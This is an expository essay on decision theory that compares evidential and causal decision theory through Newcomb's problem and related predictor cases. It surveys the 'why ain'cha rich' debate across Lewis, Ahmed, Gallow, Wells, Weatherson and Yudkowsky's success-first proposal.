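# Judging decision theories by how their followers fare in predictor problems

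## Newcomb's problem and the two standard decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how to choose well, given what one wants and believes. It does not evaluate the wants themselves. A decision theory is a general rule for picking out the rational choice in any situation. Philosophers usually argue for such a rule from principles that seem hard to deny, or from the answers it gives in cases where most people feel sure what the right answer is. A smaller group imagines agents who follow rival theories in the same situations, and ranks the theories by how well those agents do. Greene (2018) defends this method in *Success-First Decision Theories* and likens the decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist who tests how well medicines work.

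In most everyday choices, followers of the two leading decision theories would fare equally well. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, pointed out that the theories agree in normal circumstances, and concluded that intuitions about familiar choices cannot settle which is right. Their recommendations differ in predictor problems, where the payoffs depend on a forecast, usually made earlier, of what the agent will choose. Newcomb's problem is the best known of these.

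### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay. An agent faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and it put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nothing she does now can change what is in either box. She knows all of this and wants as much money as she can get.

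| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. For their calculations, Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, assumed that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. We use the same figure here. About 90 of every 100 people who one-box therefore find the million in the opaque box, while about 90 of every 100 who two-box find it empty.

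The phrase "whichever choice the agent makes" rules out another reading of a 90% record. Schmidtz and Wright, following the philosopher Isaac Levi, note that such a record could also mean that 90% of the people whom the predictor expects to one-box do so, and that the two readings are not equivalent. Suppose a predictor expects only 10 people in 1,000 to one-box, and is right about 90% of those 10 and 90% of the other 990. Then 9 of the 10 one-box, but so do 99 of the other 990, so only 9 of the 108 one-boxers get the million.

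### Evidential decision theory

The two theories share a piece of machinery. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome; since this agent cares only about money, dollars can stand in for it. An act may lead to different outcomes depending on the state of the world, for instance on whether the opaque box is full. The act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability:

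EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Here A is an act, S ranges over a set of states, exactly one of which must hold, and Σ sums the products over all the states. On both theories, the agent should choose the act with the highest total. The theories differ on what "if" means.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act:

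EU_evidential(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

To apply the formula, the agent supposes that she has just learned which act she performs, revises her beliefs about everything else in the light of that news, and asks how well she can then expect to do. Learning that she one-boxes would make her 90% confident of a full box. Learning that she two-boxes would make her 90% confident of an empty one. So:

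One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box, since one-boxing has a far higher expected payoff. The predictor could be much less accurate without changing this choice. With these prizes, the two expected payoffs are equal at an accuracy of 50.05%, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin flip is enough.

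### Causal decision theory

Causal decision theorists think that this calculation confuses evidence of a good outcome with a means of producing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next will too, but the first toss does not affect the second. Similarly, one-boxing is evidence that the opaque box contains the million, but it does not cause the money to be there.

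Causal decision theory (CDT) accordingly weighs an act by what it would bring about, and holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker sketched the idea in a letter of 1972: in place of the probability of a state given the act, use the probability that the state would obtain if the agent were to perform the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out in print six years later. David Lewis's version of 1981 has the simplest formula:

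EU_causal(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

Each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The important feature is that P(K) contains no mention of the act. In Newcomb's problem the hypotheses come down to two, that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Let p be the agent's probability that it is full. Then:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

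Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead, whatever the probability p that the box is full. An agent who thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty calculates $501,000 for two-boxing and $500,000 for one-boxing. If she notices that she is about to two-box and becomes nearly sure that the predictor foresaw it, her p and both totals fall, but the difference is still $1,000.

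CDT's reasoning can be easier to see in a version of the problem without boxes. James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, gives one in a passage that Greene quotes. On a Monday, a rich psychologist who knows you very well offers you $1,000. He explains that last Friday he paid $1 million into your bank account if he thought you would refuse the offer, and nothing if he thought you would accept. Your choice can't change what is already in the account, so refusing leaves you $1,000 poorer than accepting would have.

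### Dominance, and when to trust it

The causal verdict can be reached more simply, without probabilities. One act dominates another if it turns out better in every possible state. In the table above, two-boxing (the bottom row) pays $1,000 more than one-boxing (the top row) in both columns, so two-boxing dominates, and further calculation may seem unnecessary.

However, an agent may rely on dominance reasoning only if the states do not depend on which act she chooses. Suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that if she is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and if she is going to fail, it is also wasted effort, so she should not study. She has compared the options separately for passing and failing, as if her chance of passing were the same whether or not she studies, when in fact passing depends on studying.

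Everyone accepts that condition, but "depend" has two meanings. States are probabilistically independent of an act if learning of the act would not change their probabilities, and causally independent of it if the act has no influence on them. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the whole division between the theories to this ambiguity, with EDT requiring probabilistic independence and CDT requiring causal independence. The contents of the opaque box are causally but not probabilistically independent of the choice. So the causal theorist thinks the dominance argument is sound, while the evidential theorist thinks it repeats the student's mistake, at a cost of several hundred thousand dollars.

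Redrawing the table does not get around the disagreement, though it can look as if it should. Schmidtz and Wright set out the same four payoffs under different headings:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither row dominates, and the left-hand column, where the predictor is right, seems to have a 90% probability whatever the agent does, which makes one-boxing the obvious choice. A causal theorist will answer that the agent's choice affects whether the predictor is right. If the box is full, the forecast is correct if she takes only that box and wrong if she takes both. The chance that the forecast would be right if she one-boxed is therefore p, the chance that the box is full, and if she two-boxed it would be 1 − p. With these probabilities, the expected payoff of two-boxing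 is again $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits Nozick with a more everyday version of the case for two-boxing. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to leave with as much money as possible. She will advise you to take both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. You know this without asking her, so the argument doesn't depend on there being such a friend. An evidential theorist can reply by pointing to everyone who has played before and asking whether you would rather join the one-boxers or the two-boxers. Philosophers have argued over the problem for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus.

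All of this assumes the agent is certain that her choice does not affect what is in the boxes. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that, but only the opaque one if they could not rule out an influence. The prizes are so unequal that a very small doubt is enough for CDT to recommend one-boxing. It does so once the agent gives a probability above one in 800 to the hypothesis that her choice fixes the contents with 90% reliability. Someone who feels drawn to one-boxing may therefore just doubt that her choice has no effect, and that is not evidence against CDT.

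### Two related cases

In the transparent version of the problem, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. The predictor has put the million in the second box only if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind when she saw both boxes full. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), who propose a rival to both standard theories in *Functional Decision Theory*, observe that followers of EDT and CDT two-box when they find both boxes full. An EDT agent does so because, once she has seen the million, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there.

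The smoking lesion problem replaces the predictor with a gene. In this hypothetical world, the gene causes people to enjoy smoking and also causes lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent who would like to smoke does not know whether she has the gene. If the pleasure of smoking is worth $1,000 and freedom from cancer is worth $1,000,000, the payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with smoking in the place of two-boxing.

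An agent who follows CDT smokes, because abstaining would not protect her. On the simple form of EDT she abstains, because smoking would be bad news about her genes, and to most people this looks like a mistake. Some defenders of EDT deny that the theory has this consequence. They argue that if the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, an agent who feels the desire already has the bad news, and smoking gives her no further evidence. This defence is a problem for anyone who favours EDT because it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, since Yudkowsky and Soares note that the same manoeuvre can yield a version of EDT that two-boxes.

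### Acts, dispositions and theories

Two people who disagree about whether one-boxing is rational may be judging different things. One may be judging the act of taking one box or two on this occasion, after the forecast has been made. Judging an act means comparing it with the other options the agent has at that moment.

The other may be thinking of a disposition, a settled tendency to choose in a certain way. An agent has her dispositions before she chooses, so a predictor can detect them and act on them. Because the disposition comes before the prediction and the act comes after it, the verdicts on the two can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which a rational person who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, since this will prompt the predictor to fill the box, even though the act of one-boxing is irrational.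 The position is consistent, just as it is consistent to say that a reputation for a hot temper is useful but losing one's temper is foolish.

A decision theory covers every problem an agent could meet, so whoever adopts one acquires a disposition for each of them. An agent who follows EDT is disposed to one-box when the second box is opaque and to two-box when she can see the million. On the simple form of the theory, she is also disposed to abstain from smoking in the smoking lesion problem, even though she would enjoy it and it would not harm her. A theory may therefore give its followers a profitable disposition in one problem and do poorly in others. Greene accordingly treats the effects of acts and the effects of decision theories as questions for separate experiments, and holds that in Newcomb's problem, two-boxing does better if one varies only the act, while theories that recommend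 one-boxing do better if one varies the theory.

If many agents face the predictor described here, those who take one box leave with $900,000 on average, and those who take both leave with $101,000. Both sides accept these figures but disagree about whether the one-boxers' greater wealth shows anything about who chose rationally.

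## The argument that one-boxers end up richer

Many evidential decision theorists take the gap between $900,000 and $101,000 as a sign that two-boxers choose badly. In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, reported that one-boxers kept taunting his side with the question that gives their argument its name, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

Bales (2018), in *Richness and Rationality*, gives the complaint in general form: CDT is not an adequate theory of rational choice, because it leads agents to decisions that foreseeably leave them less well off than agents who decide in some other way. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, thinks this is a strong argument for one-boxing. Spelled out, it runs:

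1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers foreseeably end up with more money on average than two-boxers.
2. One-boxers and two-boxers face the same choice.
3. Of agents who face the same choice and want only money, those who foreseeably end up with less on average choose less rationally.
4. Therefore two-boxing is irrational.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow explains why the first premise concerns averages. His paper is a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer who follows EDT, and Chloe, a two-boxer looking for a causal theory she can defend. Each has played once, and Erica has won $1,000,000 to Chloe's $1,000. Chloe points out that she might have been lucky and won $1,001,000, which would hardly have shown that Erica was irrational. Erica replies that they should imagine making the choice over and over. The more often they play, the more likely their average winnings are to be close to the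 expected payoff. She adds that if an option is rational once, it is rational every time the same choice comes up, so they can judge the single choice by the long run.

Two-boxers can immediately dismiss a shorter version of the argument, which starts from the principle that an option is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. The expected return of an option is the average payoff of those who take it. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that this is just EDT's expected utility, so a one-boxer who relies on this principle assumes what they want to prove. He thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, which needs explaining, and the one-boxer proposes that this is because EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not.

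### The reply from unequal opportunities

Two-boxers instead say that one-boxers end up richer because the predictor put more money in front of them before they chose. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave this explanation in 1978, and Lewis endorsed it. A one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, while a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 would have left with nothing by taking one box.

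Wells illustrates the point with a game he calls Bluecomb. It has the same boxes and prizes as Newcomb's problem, but an observer looks at each player the day before and puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that her eyes are blue. Suppose that a blue-eyed player always takes one box and a green-eyed player always takes both. The blue-eyed player will become far richer, although she gives up $1,000 every time she plays. Nobody would infer that she chooses well. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. In his view, this property explains the one-boxers' wealth just as eye colour explains the blue-eyed player's wealth in Bluecomb.

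The one-boxer can reply that the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the box in Newcomb's problem, but not in Bluecomb. A green-eyed player knows her eye colour, so she would expect an empty box even if she took only that one. Wells himself notes that EDT therefore recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb. In Newcomb's problem the agent doesn't know whether she has the neural property, and one-boxing would be strong evidence that she does. An evidential theorist can therefore call the blue-eyed player foolish and still admire the one-boxer. The example shows that wealth is sometimes a bad guide to rationality, which both sides accept, but it doesn't show that Newcomb's problem is such a case.

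Ahmed responds more directly to the talk of opportunities. He grants that two-boxing is the better option given whatever is in the box, but says that this "looks beside the point", because people who attend to such facts consistently do worse than people who ignore them. In a separate article, he argues against the appeal to opportunities by reading Frankfurt cases, a family of thought experiments about free will, as Newcomb problems. In these cases an agent acts on her own initiative, but someone stands ready to make her do the same thing if she shows signs of choosing otherwise. A two-boxer who appeals to opportunities will have to say that the agents in these cases have certain opportunities, although many philosophers would say that they could not have done anything else.

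How convincing the reply from opportunities sounds also depends on the example. In Elga's (2020) short play *Newcomb University*, a causal decision theorist walks down a corridor putting his finger into every electrical outlet. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts that they will, it shocks them if they touch it and shocks them slightly worse if they don't. If it predicts that they won't, it never shocks them, and it plays a pleasant tune if they touch it. Touching the outlet is better in both cases, but he looks ridiculous, getting a shock every time while students and visitors walk past unharmed. In the next scene, an evidential decision theorist prepares to give her visitor a painful shock for the visitor's own good. Last week, a predictor gave the visitor twenty such shocks if it foresaw that the theorist would refrain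 today, and none if it foresaw that she would go ahead. The visitor remembers whether she received the twenty shocks, but the theorist puts her fingers in her ears to avoid finding out.

The two scenes have the same structure as Newcomb's problem, and almost no decision theorist holds a view on which both characters are irrational. Elga concludes that the presentation of at least one scene sways people's intuitions. If he is right, neither the absurdity of the man with his finger in the outlet nor the cruelty of the woman with the stun gun is strong evidence of irrationality by itself.

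### What makes two choices the same?

The argument now depends mostly on the premise that one-boxers and two-boxers face the same choice. In a 2019 draft, Gallow tests this premise with a third player, Fred. An earlier round of the game show has two transparent cups. The right cup holds $10. The left cup holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take only that cup, and is empty otherwise. Erica and Chloe both find the left cup empty. Fred finds $100 in his left cup and takes only that.

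Erica agrees that Fred should have taken the $10 as well. EDT and CDT each tell him to take both, as they do in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Yet Fred ends up with more money than Erica. Chloe therefore asks why Erica's wealth should count in favour of one-boxing if Fred's does not count in favour of leaving the $10. The argument goes back to Gibbard and Harper.

Erica answers that she and Fred faced different choices. She holds that two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Fred could see $100 where she could see an empty cup, so their evidence differed. But she and Chloe both stood before a closed box and knew the same things about it.

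This answers the objection about Fred but leaves Erica with a problem. Chloe has said all along that she and Erica had different amounts of money in front of them, and Erica must now explain why a difference in evidence makes two choices different when a difference in the contents of the box does not. Schwarz (2021), in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, finds three ways to group agents before comparing them, each with a different winner. Ahmed groups agents who have the same information when they choose, and one-boxers then come out ahead. Schwarz would group agents who face the same relevant facts outside their control, including the contents of the opaque box, and two-boxers then come out $1,000 ahead. FDT is the theory on which one chooses as if settling the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is computed. Its supporters group people who see a full box with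 people who see an empty one, and people who choose as Fred did then come out ahead of everyone else.

Schwarz infers that the argument "has EDT as a premise". Ranking options by the average payoff of agents with the same evidence amounts to ranking them by conditional expected payoff, which is what EDT tells agents to do. Ahmed notes that two-boxers win if we compare only rounds in which the box has the same contents, but he objects that nobody can justify singling out those rounds without already assuming CDT. Schwarz agrees that he has no neutral justification for his own way of sorting agents, but says that Ahmed has none either and that arguments of this kind always beg the question.

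One-boxers might offer an independent reason to group people by what they know, which is that an agent can act on her evidence but not on the contents of a closed box. But Chloe acts on her evidence too. She knows, without seeing inside, that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. She and Erica disagree about which part of their shared evidence bears on the decision, and comparing their winnings does not settle that. Bales likewise concludes that the argument leaves the debate over CDT unresolved.

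### Whose long run?

Chloe is reluctant to say that rational choice has nothing to do with how much money people make. For most of Gallow's dialogue, she looks for a causal theory that keeps some connection between the two. Her first attempt keeps Erica's appeal to the long run but changes who is included in it.

One can ask how either option would do in the long run that a one-boxer should expect, and in the one that a two-boxer should expect. In general, the average return of option A in the long run that goes with choosing B is

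R(A | B) = Σ P(K | B) × U(A and K)

The Ks are the same hypotheses as in CDT's formula. B fixes how often each one holds, and A fixes what the agent collects when it does. With the standard prizes, the four results are:

| | One-boxer's long run (full 90% of the time) | Two-boxer's long run (full 10% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

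Erica compares what each agent makes in her own long run, $900,000 for the one-boxer and $101,000 for the two-boxer. Chloe thinks that this gives Erica credit for the predictor's generosity, and that a fair comparison looks at both options within the same long run. In the two-boxer's long run, she makes $101,000 and would have made $100,000 by one-boxing. In the one-boxer's long run, she makes $900,000 and would have made $901,000 by two-boxing. So Chloe proposes that an option is irrational if the alternative would do better in the long run of an agent who chooses that option. By this test, one-boxing is irrational and two-boxing is not.

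Erica answers with another game. The players must open a black door or a white door, and a predictor that is right 80% of the time has put $100 behind the door it expected them not to open. Someone who always opens the black door will find the money behind it 20% of the time:

R(black | black) = 0.2 × $100 = $20

R(white | black) = 0.8 × $100 = $80

White would have done better, so black is irrational by Chloe's test. The doors are symmetrical, so white is irrational too, and the player has no rational option. EDT permits either door, since each averages $20 in its own long run. The game is realistic, since, as Pruss (2025) observes in *An immediate regret principle*, it needs only a friend who guesses your choices slightly better than chance. Whichever box or door you pick, you will immediately have reason to think the money is in the other. Pruss is inclined to conclude that a choice need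 not be irrational even if the agent regrets it as soon as she makes it.

Chloe next tries to judge strategies instead of single acts, where a strategy may give each option a probability, such as opening the black door half the time. She noticed that whenever she leaned towards one door, the other began to look better, until she was evenly split and had no reason to lean either way. If she stayed evenly split over many rounds, the money would be behind each door half the time. With the money placed that way, any strategy would seem to average $50, so she finds nothing to improve on. Some causal theorists, including Brian Skyrms and James Joyce, recommend settling into this kind of equilibrium.

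But Chloe's strategy averages $20, not $50, because the predictor is right about 80% of her choices, including those she makes by the mental equivalent of a coin toss. She could collect $50 only if the predictor lost its accuracy. Erica illustrates the loss with a game of two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor, which is right 90% of the time, expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. Chloe's equilibrium is to take X seven times in eight. The $100 is then in X 20% of the time, so the two envelopes look equally good to her. But she averages $11.25, while Erica takes Y every time and gets $20. Chloe admits that, because she knows she is predictable, she should not judge her choices by how they would do if she were unpredictable.

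The theory she ends with gives up the search for a single long run. She lets each agent face her own, as Erica wanted, but measures something other than final wealth. The loss of an option A is the amount by which the alternative would have done better in A's own long run:

L(A) = R(alternative | A) − R(A | A)

An option is irrational if the alternative has a smaller loss. One-boxing has a loss of $1,000, because the agent took $900,000 when $901,000 was available. Two-boxing has a loss of minus $1,000, a gain of $1,000, so it is the rational choice. Choosing either door loses $60, and both are permissible because the loss is unavoidable. Taking X loses $10, because it averages $10 when Y would have paid $20. Taking Y loses $70, because it pays $20 when X would have averaged $90. Chloe therefore has to take X.

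Erica is still unimpressed, because she makes $20 a round from the envelopes and Chloe makes $10. Chloe replies that rational people distinguish the wealth the world hands them from the wealth their choices create, and do not aim at long-run wealth as such. An heir may be richer than a good investor without being wiser. Erica suggests measuring the wealth each of them created by how much her fortune grew when she chose, which would credit Erica with the million. Chloe answers that the predictor could have paid the million into Erica's bank account the day before, as the psychologist does in Joyce's version. Erica's fortune would then not have grown when she chose, but nothing important about the choice would be different. So Chloe thinks the right measure is the difference between what an agent ends up with and what she would have had if she had chosen otherwise.

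Erica finally argues that she ends up so much richer than Chloe in the long run precisely because she leaves the $1,000 behind. Chloe points out that the choice in one round doesn't influence the prediction for the next, so the predictor could have made every prediction before the first round. Erica concedes that leaving the money does not cause the millions to be there, but holds that it is evidence that they are. She thinks this is enough to give her the credit for them, but neither persuades the other.

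The envelope game seems to me to be harder on Chloe's theory than Newcomb's problem is.

A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 can say that she would have had nothing if she had taken only one box. Someone who takes X finds it empty nine times in ten, and each time she would have had $20 by taking Y. She can't claim that she took the option with more money in it, only that the rare $100 makes her average shortfall smaller than it would have been with Y.

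### Cases in which followers of EDT end up poorer

Lewis looked for a case in which two-boxers could make the same taunt against one-boxers, and concluded that there could not be one. A two-boxer can be certain, as she chooses, that the option she thinks irrational comes with a large reward already in place. A follower of EDT can never be certain of this, because EDT would then recommend the rewarded option. Later philosophers have looked for cases in which followers of EDT lose out in some other way.

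Frank Arntzenius proposed a predictor problem in 2008 that involves betting on baseball. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, you must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. Before you choose, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win your bet, but not which bet you will make.

| | Told "you will win" | Told "you will lose" |
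|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 |

Whatever the predictor tells you, betting on the Red Sox leaves you $1 better off than betting on the Yankees, so EDT recommends it every time. But the Red Sox lose nine games in ten, so EDT's followers lose an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius held that CDT recommends betting on the Yankees, since your bet has no influence on the game, and that CDT's followers gain an average of 70 cents a game.

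Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, answer that the example is subtly incoherent. Wells, though he opposes EDT, agrees that it fails, and explains why. Before the predictor speaks, the Yankees are the better bet, but EDT does not yet recommend the Red Sox. After it speaks, EDT recommends the Red Sox, but among people who have heard the same thing, those who bet on the Red Sox always do better. EDT's followers look poorer only if one combines the advice EDT gives after the predictor speaks with the average returns from before. CDT's advice is also less steady than Arntzenius supposed. If a follower of CDT hears that she will lose and is confident that she will bet on the Yankees, she must be confident that the Yankees will lose, which makes the Red Sox the better bet.

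This defence of EDT should make a one-boxer slightly uncomfortable. It divides the bettors into groups, finds that one option does better within every group, and sets aside the overall average, which favours the other option. Two-boxers do the same when they divide players by the contents of the box. To distinguish the two cases, the evidential theorist must insist that the bettors know which group they are in while Newcomb's players do not, which reopens the dispute over what makes two choices the same.

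Wells set out to build a case that gives everyone an equal opportunity. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying is plainly foolish, since the box is the same either way. After the toss, a reliable predictor forecasts whether you will pay, and then sets a light:

- If the box holds the cheque and the forecast is that you will take it for free, the light is on.
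- If the box holds the bill and the forecast is that you will pay for it, the light is off.
- Otherwise a second coin toss decides whether the light is on or off.

Suppose for simplicity that the forecast is never wrong, and that you see the light on. If you pay for the box, the forecast was that you would, so the light can be on only if the box holds the cheque, and you gain $3,000 for certain. If you take the box for free, there is a one in three chance that it holds the bill, and your expected gain is about $2,667. If the light is off, you lose $4,000 for certain by taking the box for free, but your expected loss is about $3,667 if you pay for it. Paying is therefore the rational choice under EDT whether the light is on or off.

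You may also pay $2,000 to avoid seeing the light. A follower of EDT who thinks ahead knows that she will pay for the box if she looks, and that people who pay for it lose $2,000 on average. People who take it for free gain $1,000. She therefore pays the fee, takes the box for free without looking, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000. The coin gave neither an advantage, so Wells argues that this time the best explanation of the difference is that EDT gives bad advice.

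An evidential theorist may object that she ends up poorer because she cannot commit in advance. If she could bind herself at the start to look and then take the box for free, EDT would recommend doing so. Wells replies that the follower of CDT cannot bind herself either and still ends up richer, so this inability cannot explain the difference.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, offers a more serious objection. He claims that Wells's example contains four decision problems rather than one, and that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, explains the objection in terms of the agents' evidence. When the two agents decide whether to pay the fee, one expects to follow EDT later and the other expects to follow CDT, so they do not start from the same position. Weatherson thinks this proves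 too much, because in Newcomb's problem too, a two-boxer expects an empty box and a one-boxer expects a full one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original argument fails along with Wells's.

Ahmed's side can require that the agents being compared agree about what follows from each option, which rules out Wells's comparison but keeps Newcomb's. In Newcomb's problem, Erica and Chloe agree that taking one box would indicate that it is full, and that taking both would indicate that it is empty. When deciding whether to look at Wells's light, they disagree about what looking would lead to, because one expects to pay for the box afterwards and the other does not.

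Weatherson's own example is meant to avoid the issue. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon that has not seen the coin, but has accurately predicted the player's plan, then guesses how it landed. The player's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
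| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "Up". After tails, a follower of EDT says "Down", because she expects 44 from "Down" and an average of 34 from "Up". If she says "Down", the demon will have foreseen it and will guess correctly, whereas "Up" would leave the demon guessing at random. But her announcements reveal how the coin landed, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's theory says "Up" both times, so the demon learns nothing about the coin, and she averages 127.

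The evidential theorist can answer as she did about the baseball bets. Among players who have seen tails, those who say "Down" do better, and by then heads is no longer possible. Weatherson does not claim that the example refutes EDT. He concludes that EDT's defenders cannot coherently rely on the argument from riches, because which theory it favours can depend on a payoff that neither theory takes into account after tails, where they disagree. If the payoff of 400 were below 60, for example, EDT's followers would average more than Gallow's.

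Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, also think that Wells's agents face different problems, and offer a case without an exotic predictor. Lewis had accused EDT of managing the news, like an ostrich that avoids learning about a danger instead of avoiding the danger. In Isaacs and Levinstein's example, captors toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner John if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, a light flashes in each of two rounds. It flashes red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if heads, and otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light flash red in any later round, whatever the coin showed. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he decides the same way each time he sees red.

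Paying cannot affect the coin, so CDT and FDT both recommend that John keep his dollar. EDT recommends that he pay. Suppose there are 1,000 prisoners in John's position, and the captors will torture 500 of them. If none of them pays, there will be about 1,000 red flashes, 900 of them in front of prisoners who face torture, so a prisoner who sees red should be 90% confident that he is one of them. If they all pay, there will be about 1,090 red flashes, 945 of them in front of prisoners who face torture, so his confidence should be 86.7%. Paying is therefore evidence that he is less likely to face torture, and EDT counts that as well worth a dollar to a man who dreads torture, even though the captors torture the same 500 people either way.

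Isaacs and Levinstein consider some ways out for EDT, such as requiring that an option still look best once the agent has decided on it. They accept that this would probably change the verdict on John, but object that it sometimes forbids every option, as it would with the black and white doors. Ahmed's disagreement is about the word "ostrich" and does not affect what happens to John's dollar. He prefers to reserve the charge for theories that would have people manipulate their beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and EDT does not recommend that.

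An evidential theorist could also compare agents by their evidence at the moment of choice, as Ahmed does in Newcomb's problem. By that comparison, the prisoners who pay do better than those who refuse, because torture follows a smaller share of the red flashes they see. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that this is only because the payers have bought extra red flashes. One-boxers can point to the million dollars that most of them take home, but the prisoners who pay are tortured exactly as often as those who refuse and end up a dollar or two poorer.

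## Yudkowsky's proposal to start from the agents who do best

The one-boxers who taunt David Lewis in his 1981 article *Why Ain'cha Rich?* follow Richard Jeffrey's version of EDT and offer their winnings as a reason to accept it. Cases like John's are awkward for them because their theory tells a prisoner to pay for nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, also favored taking one box but wanted a new theory. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), he suggested using agents' winnings as a guide in looking for one.

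Decision theorists usually begin with a view of which choices are reasonable, and then ask how reasonable agents fare. If these agents fare badly, as followers of CDT do in Newcomb's problem, the theorist can keep the view and blame the predictor. Yudkowsky reverses the order. Written out as a procedure, his proposal is:

1. Take a set of decision problems and work out how agents who choose in different ways would fare in them.
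2. Rank the agents by how much they end up with of what they want.
3. Form a general theory of which agents tend to come out on top, one that also covers problems outside the set.
4. Count a choice as reasonable if agents of that kind would make it.

### What the procedure needs

Newcomb's problem alone would be too small a sample for judging decision theories, because someone who always takes as few boxes as possible does as well there as a follower of any theory. Yudkowsky asks what would help an agent who expects to meet predictor problems but doesn't know what form they will take. A follower of CDT who foresees Newcomb's problem can commit in advance to one-boxing, but to prepare for problems she can't foresee, she would need a disposition that does well in general.

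In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) tells the theorist to use her present beliefs about how the world works to predict how each agent would fare, so nobody has to run the games. A causal decision theorist can make these predictions as well as anyone, and she already accepts that one-boxers end up richer.

Some problems would mislead her, though. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses and 99% of those who don't. Without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. Most chewers have the gene, so abscesses kill far more chewers than non-chewers. Someone who only studied the survivors would give up gum and so raise her own risk. Yudkowsky concedes that chewers with the gene do worse, and expect to do worse, than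 non-chewers without it, but he doesn't consider them any less rational. He therefore relies on decision-determined problems, in which payoffs depend only on what the agent chooses or would choose, not on how she reaches the choice.

The ranking also needs a measure of success. Yudkowsky's slogan is that rational agents should "WIN", meaning that they should get whatever they care about, including other people's happiness or the good of the distant future. Money is just a convenient substitute. He insists that nobody may adjust the measure afterwards to rescue a favourite rule. The philosopher Vann McGee had argued that an agent must put an upper limit on her utilities, because otherwise someone could offer her an endless series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Yudkowsky replies that he values longer life without limit and won't stop doing so to satisfy a rule of reasoning. He compares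 such a change to deciding to prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000 so that two-boxing no longer looks bad.

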